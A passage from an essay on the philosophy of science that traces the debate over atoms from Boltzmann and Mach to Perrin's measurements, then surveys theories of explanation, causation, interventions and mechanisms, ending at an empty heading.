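where p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each and s² the average of their squared speeds. N is Avogadro's number. A chemist who weighs the gas learns the product Nm, and can then calculate that nitrogen molecules at 20 degrees typically move at about 510 metres per second. But doubling N and halving m leaves the pressure exactly as it was. No measurement of pressure, volume and weight could reveal how many molecules there were.

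The heat needed to warm a gas was a more serious problem. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree at constant pressure than at constant volume, and the theory predicts that the ratio is (n + 2)/n, where n is the number of independent ways a molecule can move and so take a share of the energy. Smooth round molecules can only travel in three directions, so n is 3 and the ratio is 5/3, or 1.67. Irregular molecules can also spin about three axes, so n is 6 and the ratio is 1.33. But the common gases have a ratio of 1.4. As van Fraassen recounts, James Clerk Maxwell concluded in 1860 that this discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Boltzmann later obtained 1.4 by supposing that the molecules have an axis of symmetry, which makes n 5. But physicists also had reason to think that molecules vibrate, and they had no good reason within the theory to exclude the vibrations from a share of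 the energy. They found the explanation decades later in quantum theory.

Physicists also remembered that the heat substance and magnetic fluids had been discarded. But there was some evidence for atoms: according to the Einstein Papers Project, different methods of estimating the size of molecules often agreed surprisingly well by 1900. It was reasonable in 1895 to remain undecided about atoms. Ostwald went further and proposed to build physics without them, betting that energetics could take their place.

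### Boltzmann's replies

Boltzmann became the best-known defender of atoms, but contrary to legend, he was not isolated. Berlin offered him Kirchhoff's chair in 1888, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*. In *On Energetics* (1896), Boltzmann replied to Helm and Ostwald that nobody had given an energetic account of melting, evaporation and the properties of gases. On the atomic picture, a solid melts when its particles move violently enough to creep past one another, and a liquid evaporates when they fly off its surface. He added that chemists used the arrangement of atoms to work out how many compounds could share one composition. For example, if carbon forms four bonds and hydrogen one, then four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms can join in only two ways, which matches the number of such compounds chemists know.

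In 1897 he took on a more careful opponent, the physicist who writes down differential equations for what instruments show and claims to add nothing. His example was Joseph Fourier's equation for the flow of heat. To say what it means, Boltzmann argued, we have to imagine a body as a large number of separate elements. After each short interval, every element takes the average temperature of its neighbours. In a thin rod, if three neighbouring elements are at 10, 40 and 90 degrees, the middle one moves to 50. For elements a distance h apart and intervals of length τ, the rule is

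T(x, t + τ) = ½[T(x − h, t) + T(x + h, t)].

We then make h and τ smaller and smaller, keeping h²/τ fixed, until further shrinking no longer affects the result. In the limit this is Fourier's equation,

∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂x², with k = h²/2τ.

A physicist who treats the limit of infinitely many elements as the truth is claiming that no measurement, however fine, will ever show a difference between that limit and a real body. No experiment had established this, so Boltzmann concluded that a picture with a very large but finite number of elements goes less far beyond the facts.

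Boltzmann was right that the heat equation does more than record observations, but his argument gives little support to molecules in particular. Engineers still calculate heat flow by dividing a metal plate into small squares, without believing that the plate consists of squares. Boltzmann called his elements "atoms in the most general sense", which stretches the word "atoms". His argument shows that both sides were using hypotheses, but not which hypothesis is better.

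Boltzmann's other argument, from an 1899 address in Munich, is stronger. Everyone agreed that the equations of physics would need correcting. A physicist with a theory of molecules can calculate where to look for their failures, while one without a hypothesis can only keep measuring and hope to find them. Boltzmann gave the example of Kirchhoff, who trusted his equations of fluid flow and concluded that pressure could not vary from place to place in a gas that conducts heat, although molecular theory implies that it can.

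Maxwell had already provided an example. In the kinetic theory, the viscosity of a gas, its internal friction, is roughly a third of its density times the average speed of its molecules times the average distance they travel between collisions. Halving the density at a fixed temperature doubles that distance, so the viscosity stays the same, and thin air should slow a swinging disc as much as dense air does. Maxwell found this surprising, tested it and confirmed it over a wide range of pressures. Someone with only a table of viscosities at ordinary pressure would have had no reason to run this test.

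Boltzmann did not think such successes proved a theory true. Wilhelm Weber's theory of electricity, in which electric particles acted on one another directly across empty space, correctly implied that moving charges act differently from stationary ones. By the time an experiment confirmed this, physicists had abandoned Weber's theory for Maxwell's, which implied it too. Boltzmann accepted that two quite different theories might be equally simple and fit the phenomena equally well, and he was willing to call both correct. He still ended an 1897 paper by saying of molecules, "but they do move!", as the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906)* (2010) records.

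### Hertz's images

Heinrich Hertz, who had confirmed Maxwell's theory by producing electric waves, took a position between Boltzmann's and Mach's. In *The Principles of Mechanics* (1894) he described theories as images that we make of things. The logical consequences of an image should match the physical consequences of the things it depicts. Many images can satisfy this condition, so Hertz proposed three tests. An image is permissible if it does not contradict the laws of thought, and correct if its essential relations do not conflict with experience. It is appropriate if it captures many of the object's essential relations and includes few superfluous ones.

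Hertz found the usual mechanics correct so far, but thought it assumed far too many forces. When a piece of iron rests on a table, physicists suppose that magnetic, electrical and gravitational forces act on every atom of it, some of them strong enough to tear it apart, and that they all happen to cancel. Kirchhoff's hanging lamp, with its unknown upward and downward pulls, was a simpler example of the same problem. Hertz replaced these forces with hidden masses, which differ from ordinary matter only in that we cannot perceive them, and which direct the motion of visible bodies by being rigidly connected to them.

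Some historians have counted Hertz among Mach's followers. The two praised each other's books, and both wanted force to lose its place as a basic idea. Preston (2008), in *Mach and Hertz's mechanics*, argues that the resemblance is superficial. Hertz wrote that physicists were now convinced that matter consists of atoms, though they knew too little about atoms to base mechanics on them. He also said that his test of appropriateness had nothing to do with practical needs, whereas the whole purpose of Mach's economy of thought was to save people labour. Mach considered Hertz's hidden masses occult. To show how they might work, Mach took a body moving in a circle and replaced the pull towards the centre with an identical body at the other end of a rigid rod, moving the opposite way. He thought this much worse than simply stating the acceleration.

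Preston seems to me to have the stronger argument in this dispute, since a follower of Mach would hardly posit invisible matter. But the hidden masses did not succeed. Boltzmann could not find a set that worked for even one simple mechanical problem, and in 1898 he put the question to a meeting of scientists.

### A grain in water

Tiny grains suspended in water never stop jittering. The botanist Robert Brown studied this in 1827, and by the end of the century some physicists suspected that molecules were hitting the grains. In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far a grain should travel if this was the cause.

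He treated the grain as a very large molecule. Suppose a steady force F pulls many such grains towards one side of a vessel. Each drifts at a speed F/(6πηa), where a is its radius and η is the viscosity of the water. As the grains crowd together, their random motion carries more of them back than forward. If they behave like gas molecules, the two flows balance when the concentration changes by a fraction FN/RT per metre, where T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant, which chemists had already measured. Writing D for the rate of random spreading, the balance is

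F/(6πηa) = D × FN/RT, so D = RT/(6πηaN).

The force has cancelled, so the result also holds for grains that nothing is pulling. Random steps to the left and right cancel on average, but their squares add up, and the average squared distance along one axis after a time t is

x² = 2Dt = RTt/(3πηaN).

For a sphere of radius 0.5 micrometres in water at 20 degrees Celsius, the temperature T is 293 K, the viscosity η is 0.001 Pa·s and the gas constant R is 8.314 J/(mol·K). If N is 6.02 × 10²³ per mole, D is 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ square metres per second. Over 60 seconds, x² is 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres, and its square root is about 7 micrometres. Einstein got 6 micrometres because he used a higher viscosity for water.

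In four minutes the grain typically gets 14 micrometres away, twice as far as in one minute, because the distance grows with the square root of the time. This explains why earlier attempts to measure the speed of the grains had gone wrong. Checking the position once a second gives a speed of about 0.9 micrometres per second, while checking once a minute gives 0.12. Experimenters learned from the formula that they should measure displacement instead.

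The formula also contains N without m. If N were ten times larger, the grain would move only 2.3 micrometres in a minute, and in perfectly continuous water it would not move at all. Boltzmann had complained that physicists assumed nobody would ever observe a difference between matter and its continuous limit, but a good microscope was enough to observe this one.

### Perrin counts molecules

The French physicist Jean Perrin began with a different experiment, and as van Fraassen stresses, he did not need Einstein's formula for it. Air thins out with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin reasoned that grains in water should do the same over a much shorter distance. He prepared grains of gamboge, a yellow resin used in paint, and counted them under a microscope at different depths. In one series, with grains about 0.2 micrometres in radius,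 the counts at heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 micrometres were in the proportion 100, 47, 23 and 12. If H is the height over which the count falls to 37 per cent, and m′ is the mass of a grain minus that of the water it displaces, then

m′gH = RT/N,

where g is the acceleration of gravity. Everything but N can be measured.

Perrin and his students then tracked displacements and used Einstein's formula. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, he compared the results with values from quite different parts of physics. Some of those values are listed below.

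| Method | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Thinning of grains with height | 6.8 |
| Displacement of grains | 6.9 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Helium given off by radium | 6.4 |

The modern value is 6.02, so the three results from grains are between 8 and 15 per cent too high. The methods are also less independent than they look in the table. The three that use grains all assume that a grain has the same average energy as a molecule, and Perrin admitted that nobody could assert this "without hesitation". An error in that assumption could have shifted all three results together, but it could not have affected the last row, which I find the most persuasive in the table. Physicists had counted the particles that radium shoots out, each of which becomes a helium atom, and had measured how much helium gas collects. Dividing one figure by the other gives N without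 any theory of heat.

Ostwald came to accept atoms. In the preface to a new edition of his chemistry textbook, written in 1908, he said that experimenters now had proof that matter is grainy, and he cited the work on Brownian motion. Mach had long admitted that atoms could be useful in thinking and teaching, but in 1910 he wrote that if physicists required belief in the reality of atoms, he would rather not count as a physicist. Preston concludes that Mach was probably never reconciled to them. Duhem rejected atoms until his death in 1916.

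### A descriptivist account of Perrin

Mach's refusal was not mere stubbornness, because a descriptivist can accept every number in Perrin's table. Perrin himself showed how. Two formulas that contain N can be combined so that it disappears. His experiment on heights gives a value for RT/N, and Einstein's formula gives another, so

m′gH = 3πηa x²/t.

This equation relates how grains thin out with height to how far they wander, without any reference to molecules. Perrin related radium to Brownian motion in the same way, and remarked that only "evident realities" enter into such a relation.

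The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that the agreement would be an incredible coincidence if molecules did not exist. Van Fraassen, who thinks science aims to get observable phenomena right, gives a different account of what Perrin accomplished. He starts from two demands that the mathematician Hermann Weyl made of any theory. Measurements must be able to fix the value of each of its quantities, with the theory's help if necessary, and different ways of fixing a value must agree. For a century the kinetic theory had met neither demand, because N was a free parameter and the results on heat conflicted. Perrin supplied the missing measurements, and they agreed. On this reading, Perrin took molecules for granted from the start, so he did not need to prove that they exist, and his measurements settled that physics should go on using atomic theories.

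Van Fraassen also observes that Perrin conceived of molecules as hard elastic spheres, which do not exist. The experiments therefore could not have proved that such molecules were real. A realist can answer that they supported a vaguer claim, that matter comes in separate units and that a mole contains about 6 or 7 × 10²³ of them. Nothing learned since has overturned that claim.

I doubt that the experiments can decide between van Fraassen and the realist, since both accept all the results. But they do count against Ostwald's policy of the 1890s. People found the equation without N by reasoning about molecules. It is easy to write down afterwards, but nobody had found it by comparing tables of settling and wandering grains. Van Fraassen's own account supports this, since he says that physicists had to keep adding hypotheses to the atomic theory before it was definite enough to test. A descriptivist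 may still hold that description is the goal of science, but has to let scientists use hidden causes to reach it.

### Infinitely many mechanisms

The mathematician Henri Poincaré raised a difficulty for the view that science should seek causal explanations. In the introduction to his *Électricité et Optique*, quoted in *Henri Poincaré*, he wrote that if a phenomenon has one complete mechanical explanation, "it will admit of an infinity of others" that fit the experiments equally well.

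He supposes that experiments on a system give us its kinetic and potential energy in terms of quantities we can observe. To explain the system mechanically, we need hidden parts whose masses and speeds give the right kinetic energy and whose positions give the right potential energy. We can use as many hidden parts as we like, and the observations impose only a limited number of conditions, so if one arrangement satisfies them, countless others do too.

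The spring from Kirchhoff's mechanics can serve as an example. A pointer sticks out of a closed box and swings with an acceleration of −25x, where x is its displacement. Inside there may be a four-kilogram block, fixed to the pointer and held by a spring that pulls with a force of 100 units per metre. Or there may be a one-kilogram block on a spring of 25 units per metre, with a lever that makes the block move twice as far as the pointer. The energies are the same in both cases:

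½ × 4 × v² = ½ × 1 × (2v)² and ½ × 100 × x² = ½ × 25 × (2x)²,

where v is the speed of the pointer. No amount of watching will reveal which box it is. Nor will hanging a one-kilogram weight on the pointer, since in either case the acceleration becomes −20x. But if someone opens the box and fixes the weight to the block, the acceleration is −20x for the first mechanism and −12.5x for the second.

Some experiments can distinguish mechanisms that look identical from outside, if the experimenter can reach the right part. Poincaré's argument then applies again to the enlarged set of results, because a single block could itself be two blocks moving together. Experiments therefore never narrow the possibilities to exactly one mechanism, and anyone who takes causal explanation to mean finding the one true machinery, down to the last part, cannot expect to achieve it.

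We can still pursue a more modest causal aim, which is to know what a change will do without knowing which mechanism is inside. Every mechanism that fits the pointer must respond in the same way to a weight hung on it. Gases are a similar historical case. As long as physicists had only the pressure law, they could choose any value of N, and each choice gave a different mechanical explanation. Work on Brownian motion and radium ruled out nearly all of these values. Poincaré had been cautious about atoms, but he accepted them in 1912, after Perrin's work, because physicists could now count them. The internal structure of the atom was still an open question.

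## How laws, interventions and mechanisms explain

Duhem left explanation to metaphysicians because he thought physicists would never agree on what lies behind appearances. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, the philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) avoided that question by defining explanation as deducing an event from general laws and particular facts.

Their first example is a mercury thermometer dipped quickly into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. The mercury then warms and expands more than the glass, so it rises. The particular facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is now in hot water. The laws state how much glass and mercury expand as they warm, and that glass conducts heat poorly. From these facts and laws together, one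 can deduce that the mercury will fall and then rise.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include at least one law that the deduction needs. The premises must also be testable by observation or experiment. Finally, they must be true, not merely well supported at the time. Otherwise, a correct explanation could stop being correct when new evidence came in. By this standard, explanations that relied on caloric, the substance heat was once thought to be, were never correct, however reasonable it once was to accept them.

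Physicists can explain laws in the same way. Kirchhoff's equations for a falling stone contain the constant g, which he took as given. From Newton's law of gravitation and the Earth's mass M and radius R, a physicist can deduce it:

g = GM/R² = 9.8 metres per second per second.

Hempel and Oppenheim's model suits a descriptivist fairly well. They wanted science to go beyond description, but the premises of their explanations are only laws and facts, which a complete description would contain anyway. When they called certain conditions the cause of an event, they meant only that events of that kind always follow conditions of that kind. They also thought that explanation and prediction have the same form, and differ only in whether someone gives the argument after the event or before it. On this view, saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst is an incomplete explanation, since nobody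 could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

### The flagpole

Suppose a flagpole of height h stands on level ground, with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is

s = h / tan θ.

For a pole 10 metres tall and a sun 40 degrees up, the shadow's length s is 11.9 metres. This deduction meets all four conditions, and it explains the shadow's length. But the equation can also be written h = s × tan θ. Someone who measures the shadow and the angle can deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall from the same law and equally true facts. That is a good way to measure a pole, but it doesn't explain the pole's height, which depends on what whoever put it up chose.

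The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* pairs the flagpole with an example from Wesley Salmon, who remarked that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". In the example, no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but it does not explain why Jones does not become pregnant, because the pills have nothing to do with it.

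Salmon's first remedy was a statistical requirement that an explanation cite only factors that change the probability of the outcome. A man's chance of pregnancy is zero with or without birth control pills, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. This requirement doesn't solve the flagpole problem, though. A pole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse. But if learning the height changes the probability of a given shadow length, then learning the shadow length also changes the probability of a given height.

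Salmon's diagnosis, which most people would accept, was that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around. But Hempel wanted to define "cause" through regularities, and this regularity holds equally well in both directions.

### Insurance and smoking

Nancy Cartwright had a practical reason for thinking that regularities are not enough. *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (Cartwright 1979) quotes a letter she received from a company that sold life insurance to college teachers. Its customers lived longer, on average, than customers of ordinary insurers, but the company admitted that it would be untrue to tell her, "if you own a TIAA life insurance policy you'll live longer". Presumably college teachers live longer anyway. In her second example, canal builders in Central America found that spraying oil on swamps stopped malaria from spreading, while burying contaminated blankets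 did nothing.

Cartwright took it to be an objective fact that some strategies work and others don't. Records show that people who buy life insurance from a certain company live longer, as do people who stop smoking, but only stopping smoking is a good way to lengthen one's life. She agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causes from laws of association, which state only how often things occur together. But she rejected his conclusion that science can do without causes, since she thought people need them to tell good strategies from useless ones.

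Associations can also hide a cause. Cartwright imagined a population in which smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it, and smokers exercise more than other people. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) added rates to this example, and a group of twenty people is enough to reproduce them.

| | Smokers | Smokers who are ill | Non-smokers | Non-smokers who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
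| Exercise | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Do not exercise | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Everyone | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Among people who exercise, one in six smokers is ill and no non-smokers are. Among people who don't exercise, all the smokers are ill, but only five in eight non-smokers are. Yet when the two groups are combined, half the smokers and half the non-smokers are ill, which makes smoking look harmless.

Cartwright concluded that researchers should look for causes within groups that are alike in every other cause of the outcome. In her rule, C causes E if and only if

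P(E | C, K) > P(E | K) for every K,

where P(E | C, K) is the probability of E given both C and K, and each K is one complete combination of the other causes of E. The rule leaves out of K anything that C itself brings about. If smoking does its damage through tar in the lungs, comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same amount of tar would hide the damage.

Her rule for strategies takes an average over the same groups, weighted by their size. Eight of the twenty people exercise and twelve do not. If all of them smoked, the expected share of ill people would be

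0.4 × 1/6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.67,

and if none of them did, it would be

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5/8 = 0.375.

This calculation assumes that exercise is the only other cause and that taking up smoking would not change how much people exercise.

Choosing the groups is the hard part. The University of California at Berkeley was once accused of discrimination because its graduate school rejected a larger share of women than of men. When statisticians looked at its 85 departments separately, the difference largely disappeared, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright asks what we would think if the difference had disappeared when applicants were grouped by how well they roller-skated. Nobody would accept that as a defence, since skating doesn't cause rejection and applying to a crowded department does. The example also answers a question Pearson left open,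 which is how to decide when a collection needs dividing. We divide it by the other causes, so we must already know something about causes.

Cartwright admitted that her rule can't define causes, because causes appear on both sides of it. She thought that two worlds could share every law of association and still differ in their causal laws. Her requirement that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every group also needs care. Either an acid or an alkaline poison can kill, but swallowing both may do no harm. She handled this by treating acid without alkali as one cause and alkali without acid as another.

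The insurance letter is a strong argument against Russell, and against Mach's proposal to replace causes with tables of dependence. It is weaker against Lewis, who also believed in causes but thought they depend on the pattern of all particular facts, past and future. Cartwright shows that the available statistics do not determine which strategies work. To refute Lewis, she would have to show that the whole history of the world does not determine this either, and the insurance example cannot show that.

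### Explanations as answers

Van Fraassen thought that philosophers had made too much of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* sets out his general view that science aims at empirically adequate theories. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it says about observable things is true, including those nobody has observed yet. Observable things are those people can perceive without instruments. By this standard, a biologist at a microscope sees an image rather than a cell, and Perrin never observed his grains of gamboge. Accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate. Scientists may also believe in molecules, but science does not require this belief.

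Van Fraassen's view is cautious, but the philosopher Gideon Rosen has questioned its particular degree of caution. The evidence collected so far fits the claim that a theory is right about everything observable no better than it fits the weaker claim that the theory is right about what people have already observed. Van Fraassen grants that he and his opponents both go beyond the evidence, but replies that taking one risk does not oblige a person to take a bigger one.

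If science aims only to get observable things right, explanation needs some other role. Van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he thinks three things determine what such a question means. The first is its topic, the fact being asked about. The second is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he didn't eat a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Or the questioner may want to know why he didn't refuse it, which calls for an account of his motives. The third is the kind of information that counts as relevant. When people ask why blood circulates, some want to hear that the heart pumps it and others that it carries oxygen to the tissues.

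On van Fraassen's account, an explanation contains the same sort of information as a description, but chosen to suit the question. He calls explanation an application of science, not part of pure science, and he gives a theory no extra credit for explaining things. He thinks Duhem helped make explanation seem mysterious by placing it beyond science.

Van Fraassen answers the flagpole problem with a short story. A visitor to a French country house asks his host why the tower in the grounds has to cast such a long shadow over the terrace. The host says he built it 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old that year, and that the tower's height determines the shadow's length. A housemaid later says that the host had killed a maid he loved, and had vowed that every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. The tower had to be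 that high to cast a long enough shadow, so van Fraassen suggests that in this setting the shadow explains the height.

The story doesn't quite support his conclusion. If a row of tall trees had blocked the evening sun from the day the builders finished, the tower would never have cast its shadow on the terrace, but it would still be 175 feet high. The host's wish for a shadow explains the height, and he had that wish before the tower was built.

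Kitcher and Salmon raised a more general objection. If questioners may count anything as relevant, then anything can explain anything. Someone who regards days of the week as relevant could explain a storm by saying it was Tuesday. If van Fraassen restricts what may count, he concedes that explanatory theories have an objective merit besides fitting the observable facts. He does rate an answer as better if it is likely to be true, if no other answer makes it redundant, and if it favours what happened over the alternatives, which "because it was Tuesday" does not.

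But the standards of probability don't cover every case, as van Fraassen's own example of sodium shows. Physicists can identify a material by its atomic structure or by the colours of light it gives off, and in current theory each determines the other. Yet many questions about the material can be answered only by citing its atomic structure. Van Fraassen holds that context selects this answer. That seems backwards, since people ask about atomic structure because they think it produces the light. His point about alternatives is sounder, and causal accounts can adopt it. For example, Eve's offer was a cause of Adam's eating an apple instead of a pear, whatever caused him to eat at all.

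### Seeing a low reading and forcing one

The example of a barometer shows what the word "produces" adds. Suppose air pressure is low on 30 per cent of days. A storm occurs with probability 0.9 after low pressure and 0.1 otherwise. The barometer tracks the pressure perfectly. On average, a thousand days would look like this.

| | Days | Days with storms |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, low reading | 300 | 270 |
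| Normal pressure, normal reading | 700 | 70 |

Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 270/300, or 0.9. Now suppose that someone forces the needle down every morning, whatever the weather. The pressure is still low on only 30 per cent of days, so the probability of a storm is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Forcing the needle up would also give 0.34, the same as leaving the barometer alone. The needle's position predicts storms very well but has no effect on them.

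The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(storm | low reading) is the probability of a storm after seeing a low reading, here 0.9. P(storm | do(low reading)) is the probability after an intervention sets the reading to low, here 0.34. Pearl represents a system by a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable responds to its direct causes. To calculate the result of an intervention, we replace the equation for the variable being set with the chosen value and leave the other equations alone. In this case we replace "the reading follows the pressure" with "the reading is low" and keep "storms depend on the pressure".

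The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for a change to count as an intervention. Suppose someone moves a barometer's needle by hand to test whether the reading causes storms. The hand alone must fix the reading, so that the air no longer influences it. The hand must not affect storms except through the reading. When the hand moves must not depend on anything that affects storms by another route. The hand must also leave the other causes of storms unchanged.

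Experimenters can easily break these conditions. Suppose an experimenter has bad knees that ache when the pressure falls, and forces the needle down only on those days. Storms follow 90 per cent of these low-pressure days, so forcing the needle down seems to bring on storms. The experimenter acts freely, so it isn't enough to define causes, as some philosophers have, as whatever free agents can use to bring about effects. Drug trials can break the conditions in another way. If patients who receive a useless drug recover faster because treatment gives them hope, the experimenter has affected their recovery by a route that bypasses the drug.

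Barometers also illustrate confounding, in which a third factor influences both of the things a researcher compares. The probability of a storm is 0.8 higher on days with a low reading than on other days, and all of that difference comes from air pressure. Confounding can also hide a real effect, as exercise did among the twenty smokers and non-smokers.

One remedy is to compare cases that are alike in the third factor. With a perfect barometer this is impossible, because the records contain no day on which the reading was low and the pressure normal. It is possible with a faulty barometer whose needle sometimes sticks at low on days of normal pressure. If storms follow only a tenth of those days, we learn that the needle does not cause them. The other remedy is to toss a coin each morning and force the needle down for heads and up for tails. The coin balances air pressure between the two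 groups of days, even if the experimenter does not know that pressure matters. In a thousand days, each group would have about 150 days of low pressure and 350 others, and so about 135 + 35 = 170 storms.

The figure of 0.34 doesn't follow from the table alone. Someone who believes that the needle controls the air, so that a low reading causes low pressure, which then causes storms, can accept every number in the table and still predict that forcing the needle down raises the probability of a storm to 0.9. This hypothesis fits the records as well as the ordinary one, that air pressure moves the needle, but implies a different result if someone forces the needle. We prefer the ordinary hypothesis because we know how people build barometers and have seen what happens when needles stick. Once somebody has forced the needle and recorded the results, a descriptivist can add them to the table, as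 with the boiler gauge. Before that, the choice between 0.34 and 0.9 depends on a causal assumption.

### Do interventions presuppose causes?

Woodward's conditions all mention causes, so critics have called accounts like his circular. They are circular if used to define causes in terms of something simpler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they can still be informative, because the conditions do not mention the particular relation under test. To find out whether the needle affects storms, we need to know that the coin determines the needle's position and that coins don't affect the weather. We don't need to know beforehand whether needles affect storms, and the experiment would be pointless if we did.

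Every causal conclusion rests on other causal beliefs. Statisticians call a belief an identification assumption if it must be true for a result to support a causal claim. It is very safe to assume that coins don't affect the weather, but less safe to assume that patients in a trial don't guess which drug they have received.

Woodward's conditions for an intervention do not mention people, although critics have also complained that interventions tie causes to what people can do. Nobody can move the Moon, but a passing star could, and we can use Newton's theory to calculate how the tides would respond. Cases are harder when we have no theory of what a change would involve, because it is then unclear what we are asking.

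For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if things had been different. On this account, the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Sawing the pole in half halves the shadow, while shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end leaves the pole as tall as before. Nor do the pills in Salmon's example explain why Jones did not become pregnant, since Jones would not have become pregnant even without them.

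Such an explanation doesn't require a strict law either. Biologists explain inheritance with Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two versions of a gene has an even chance of reaching a given offspring, even though the rule has known exceptions. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that a man who knocks over an inkwell with his knee can explain the stain on the carpet without citing a law. Hempel replied that the man tacitly assumes one. Perhaps he does, but he couldn't state it, and he still knows that the ink wouldn't have spilled if his knee hadn't hit the inkwell.

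### Parts and activities

People knew that aspirin relieves headaches long before anyone knew how. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Biologists describe a discovery like this as finding a mechanism.

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules of a neurotransmitter. These drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's electrical state. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Their organization matters too, because the cells must be close together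 and the steps must happen in order.

Machamer and colleagues ask what each arrow stands for in a mechanism that runs A → B → C. If nobody can name the activity that leads from A to B, they call the incomplete account a sketch. Their history of protein synthesis shows how sketches can be useful. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the order of the amino acids differs between proteins. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that showed where cells assemble the chains and where the energy comes from, but it had no step that could put the amino acids in order.

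In 1954 James Watson proposed such a step, in which RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, would have holes along its length whose shapes depended on the surrounding bases, the units that make up its sequence. Each kind of amino acid would fall into a hole that fitted it and join with its neighbours. The idea was easy to picture and consistent with what people knew. But most of the RNA in a cell is in the ribosomes, the particles where proteins form, and in 1958 two Soviet biochemists reported that this RNA is very similar in species whose DNA differs greatly. RNA that hardly varies could not provide the holes for such varied proteins. Biologists later found that a different kind, messenger RNA, carries the order of the amino acids from the DNA, and that small transfer RNAs bring the amino acids and pair with the messenger RNA.

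Machamer and colleagues hold that an account can make something intelligible whether or not it is correct. Watson's holes, for example, made protein synthesis intelligible even though they weren't real. Hempel and Oppenheim would not have called a false account an explanation. The feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an account is true. Watson's proposal was still useful, because it was specific enough for a comparison of species to refute it.

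Machamer and colleagues also hold that activities, rather than regularities, explain phenomena. A follower of Hume will ask what we learn from hearing that a molecule "binds" to a receptor, beyond the fact that one event regularly follows another. One answer is that we learn what to change. If signals depend on binding, a drug that occupies the receptors should block the signals, and a molecule of a slightly different shape should have less effect. This answer explains activities through interventions, which is less than Machamer and colleagues wanted, but it gives verbs like "binds" some content that an experimenter can test.

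### Which parts belong?

Many parts of the brain play no role in a given task. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes what the part does.

Receptors pass both halves of the test. Blocking them with a drug stops the signal from getting through, and making the first cell send a signal causes molecules to bind to them. The slight warmth that nerve cells give off passes only the second half. It increases when the cells signal, but removing it would leave the signals much the same, so it is a by-product. Researchers who switch off part of a neural network and watch its output are doing the first half of the test.

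Blood supply is a harder case for Craver's test. Signalling stops if blood flow stops, and blood flow increases where the brain is active, which is how brain scanners detect activity. Blood supply therefore passes both halves of the test, though most neuroscientists would say that it supports the signalling mechanism and is not part of it. The second half also does not quite fit the usual idea of an intervention. A mechanism's activity consists of what its parts do, so experimenters cannot change the activity of the whole without changing some of the parts. Craver's test is useful for identifying the parts of a mechanism, but applying it still requires judgment.

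### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that we understand a system that processes information only if we can describe it at three levels, and that a list of its parts and activities is not enough. The first, the computational level, covers what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The second covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that leads from one to the other. The third covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

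Marr used a cash register as an example. At the computational level, it adds prices. Addition is the right operation because a customer should owe the same amount whatever order the goods come in. There are many ways to add. To find 27 + 15, a machine can work in columns, writing 2 and carrying 1, or start at 27 and count up fifteen times. It can use either method whether it is built from metal wheels or transistors.

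Both procedures give 42, so a machine's procedure can't be identified from its answer alone. Its running time might help, since counting takes longer when the second number is large. An intervention might also help. If someone disables carrying in a machine that works in columns, it will give 32, whereas a machine that counts whole numbers has no carrying step. Researchers face the same problem when they try to match a neural network to an algorithm.

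Marr's levels differ from the levels in a mechanism. In a mechanism, a receptor is at a lower level than a nerve cell because it is part of the cell. A cash register's algorithm describes the machine more abstractly, leaving out what the wheels are made of, but isn't one of its parts. Looking only at small parts can also leave out something an explanation needs. As Machamer and colleagues point out, a biologist who studied a single channel in a cell's membrane in isolation would never learn that it helps the cell send signals.

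### Does more detail explain more?

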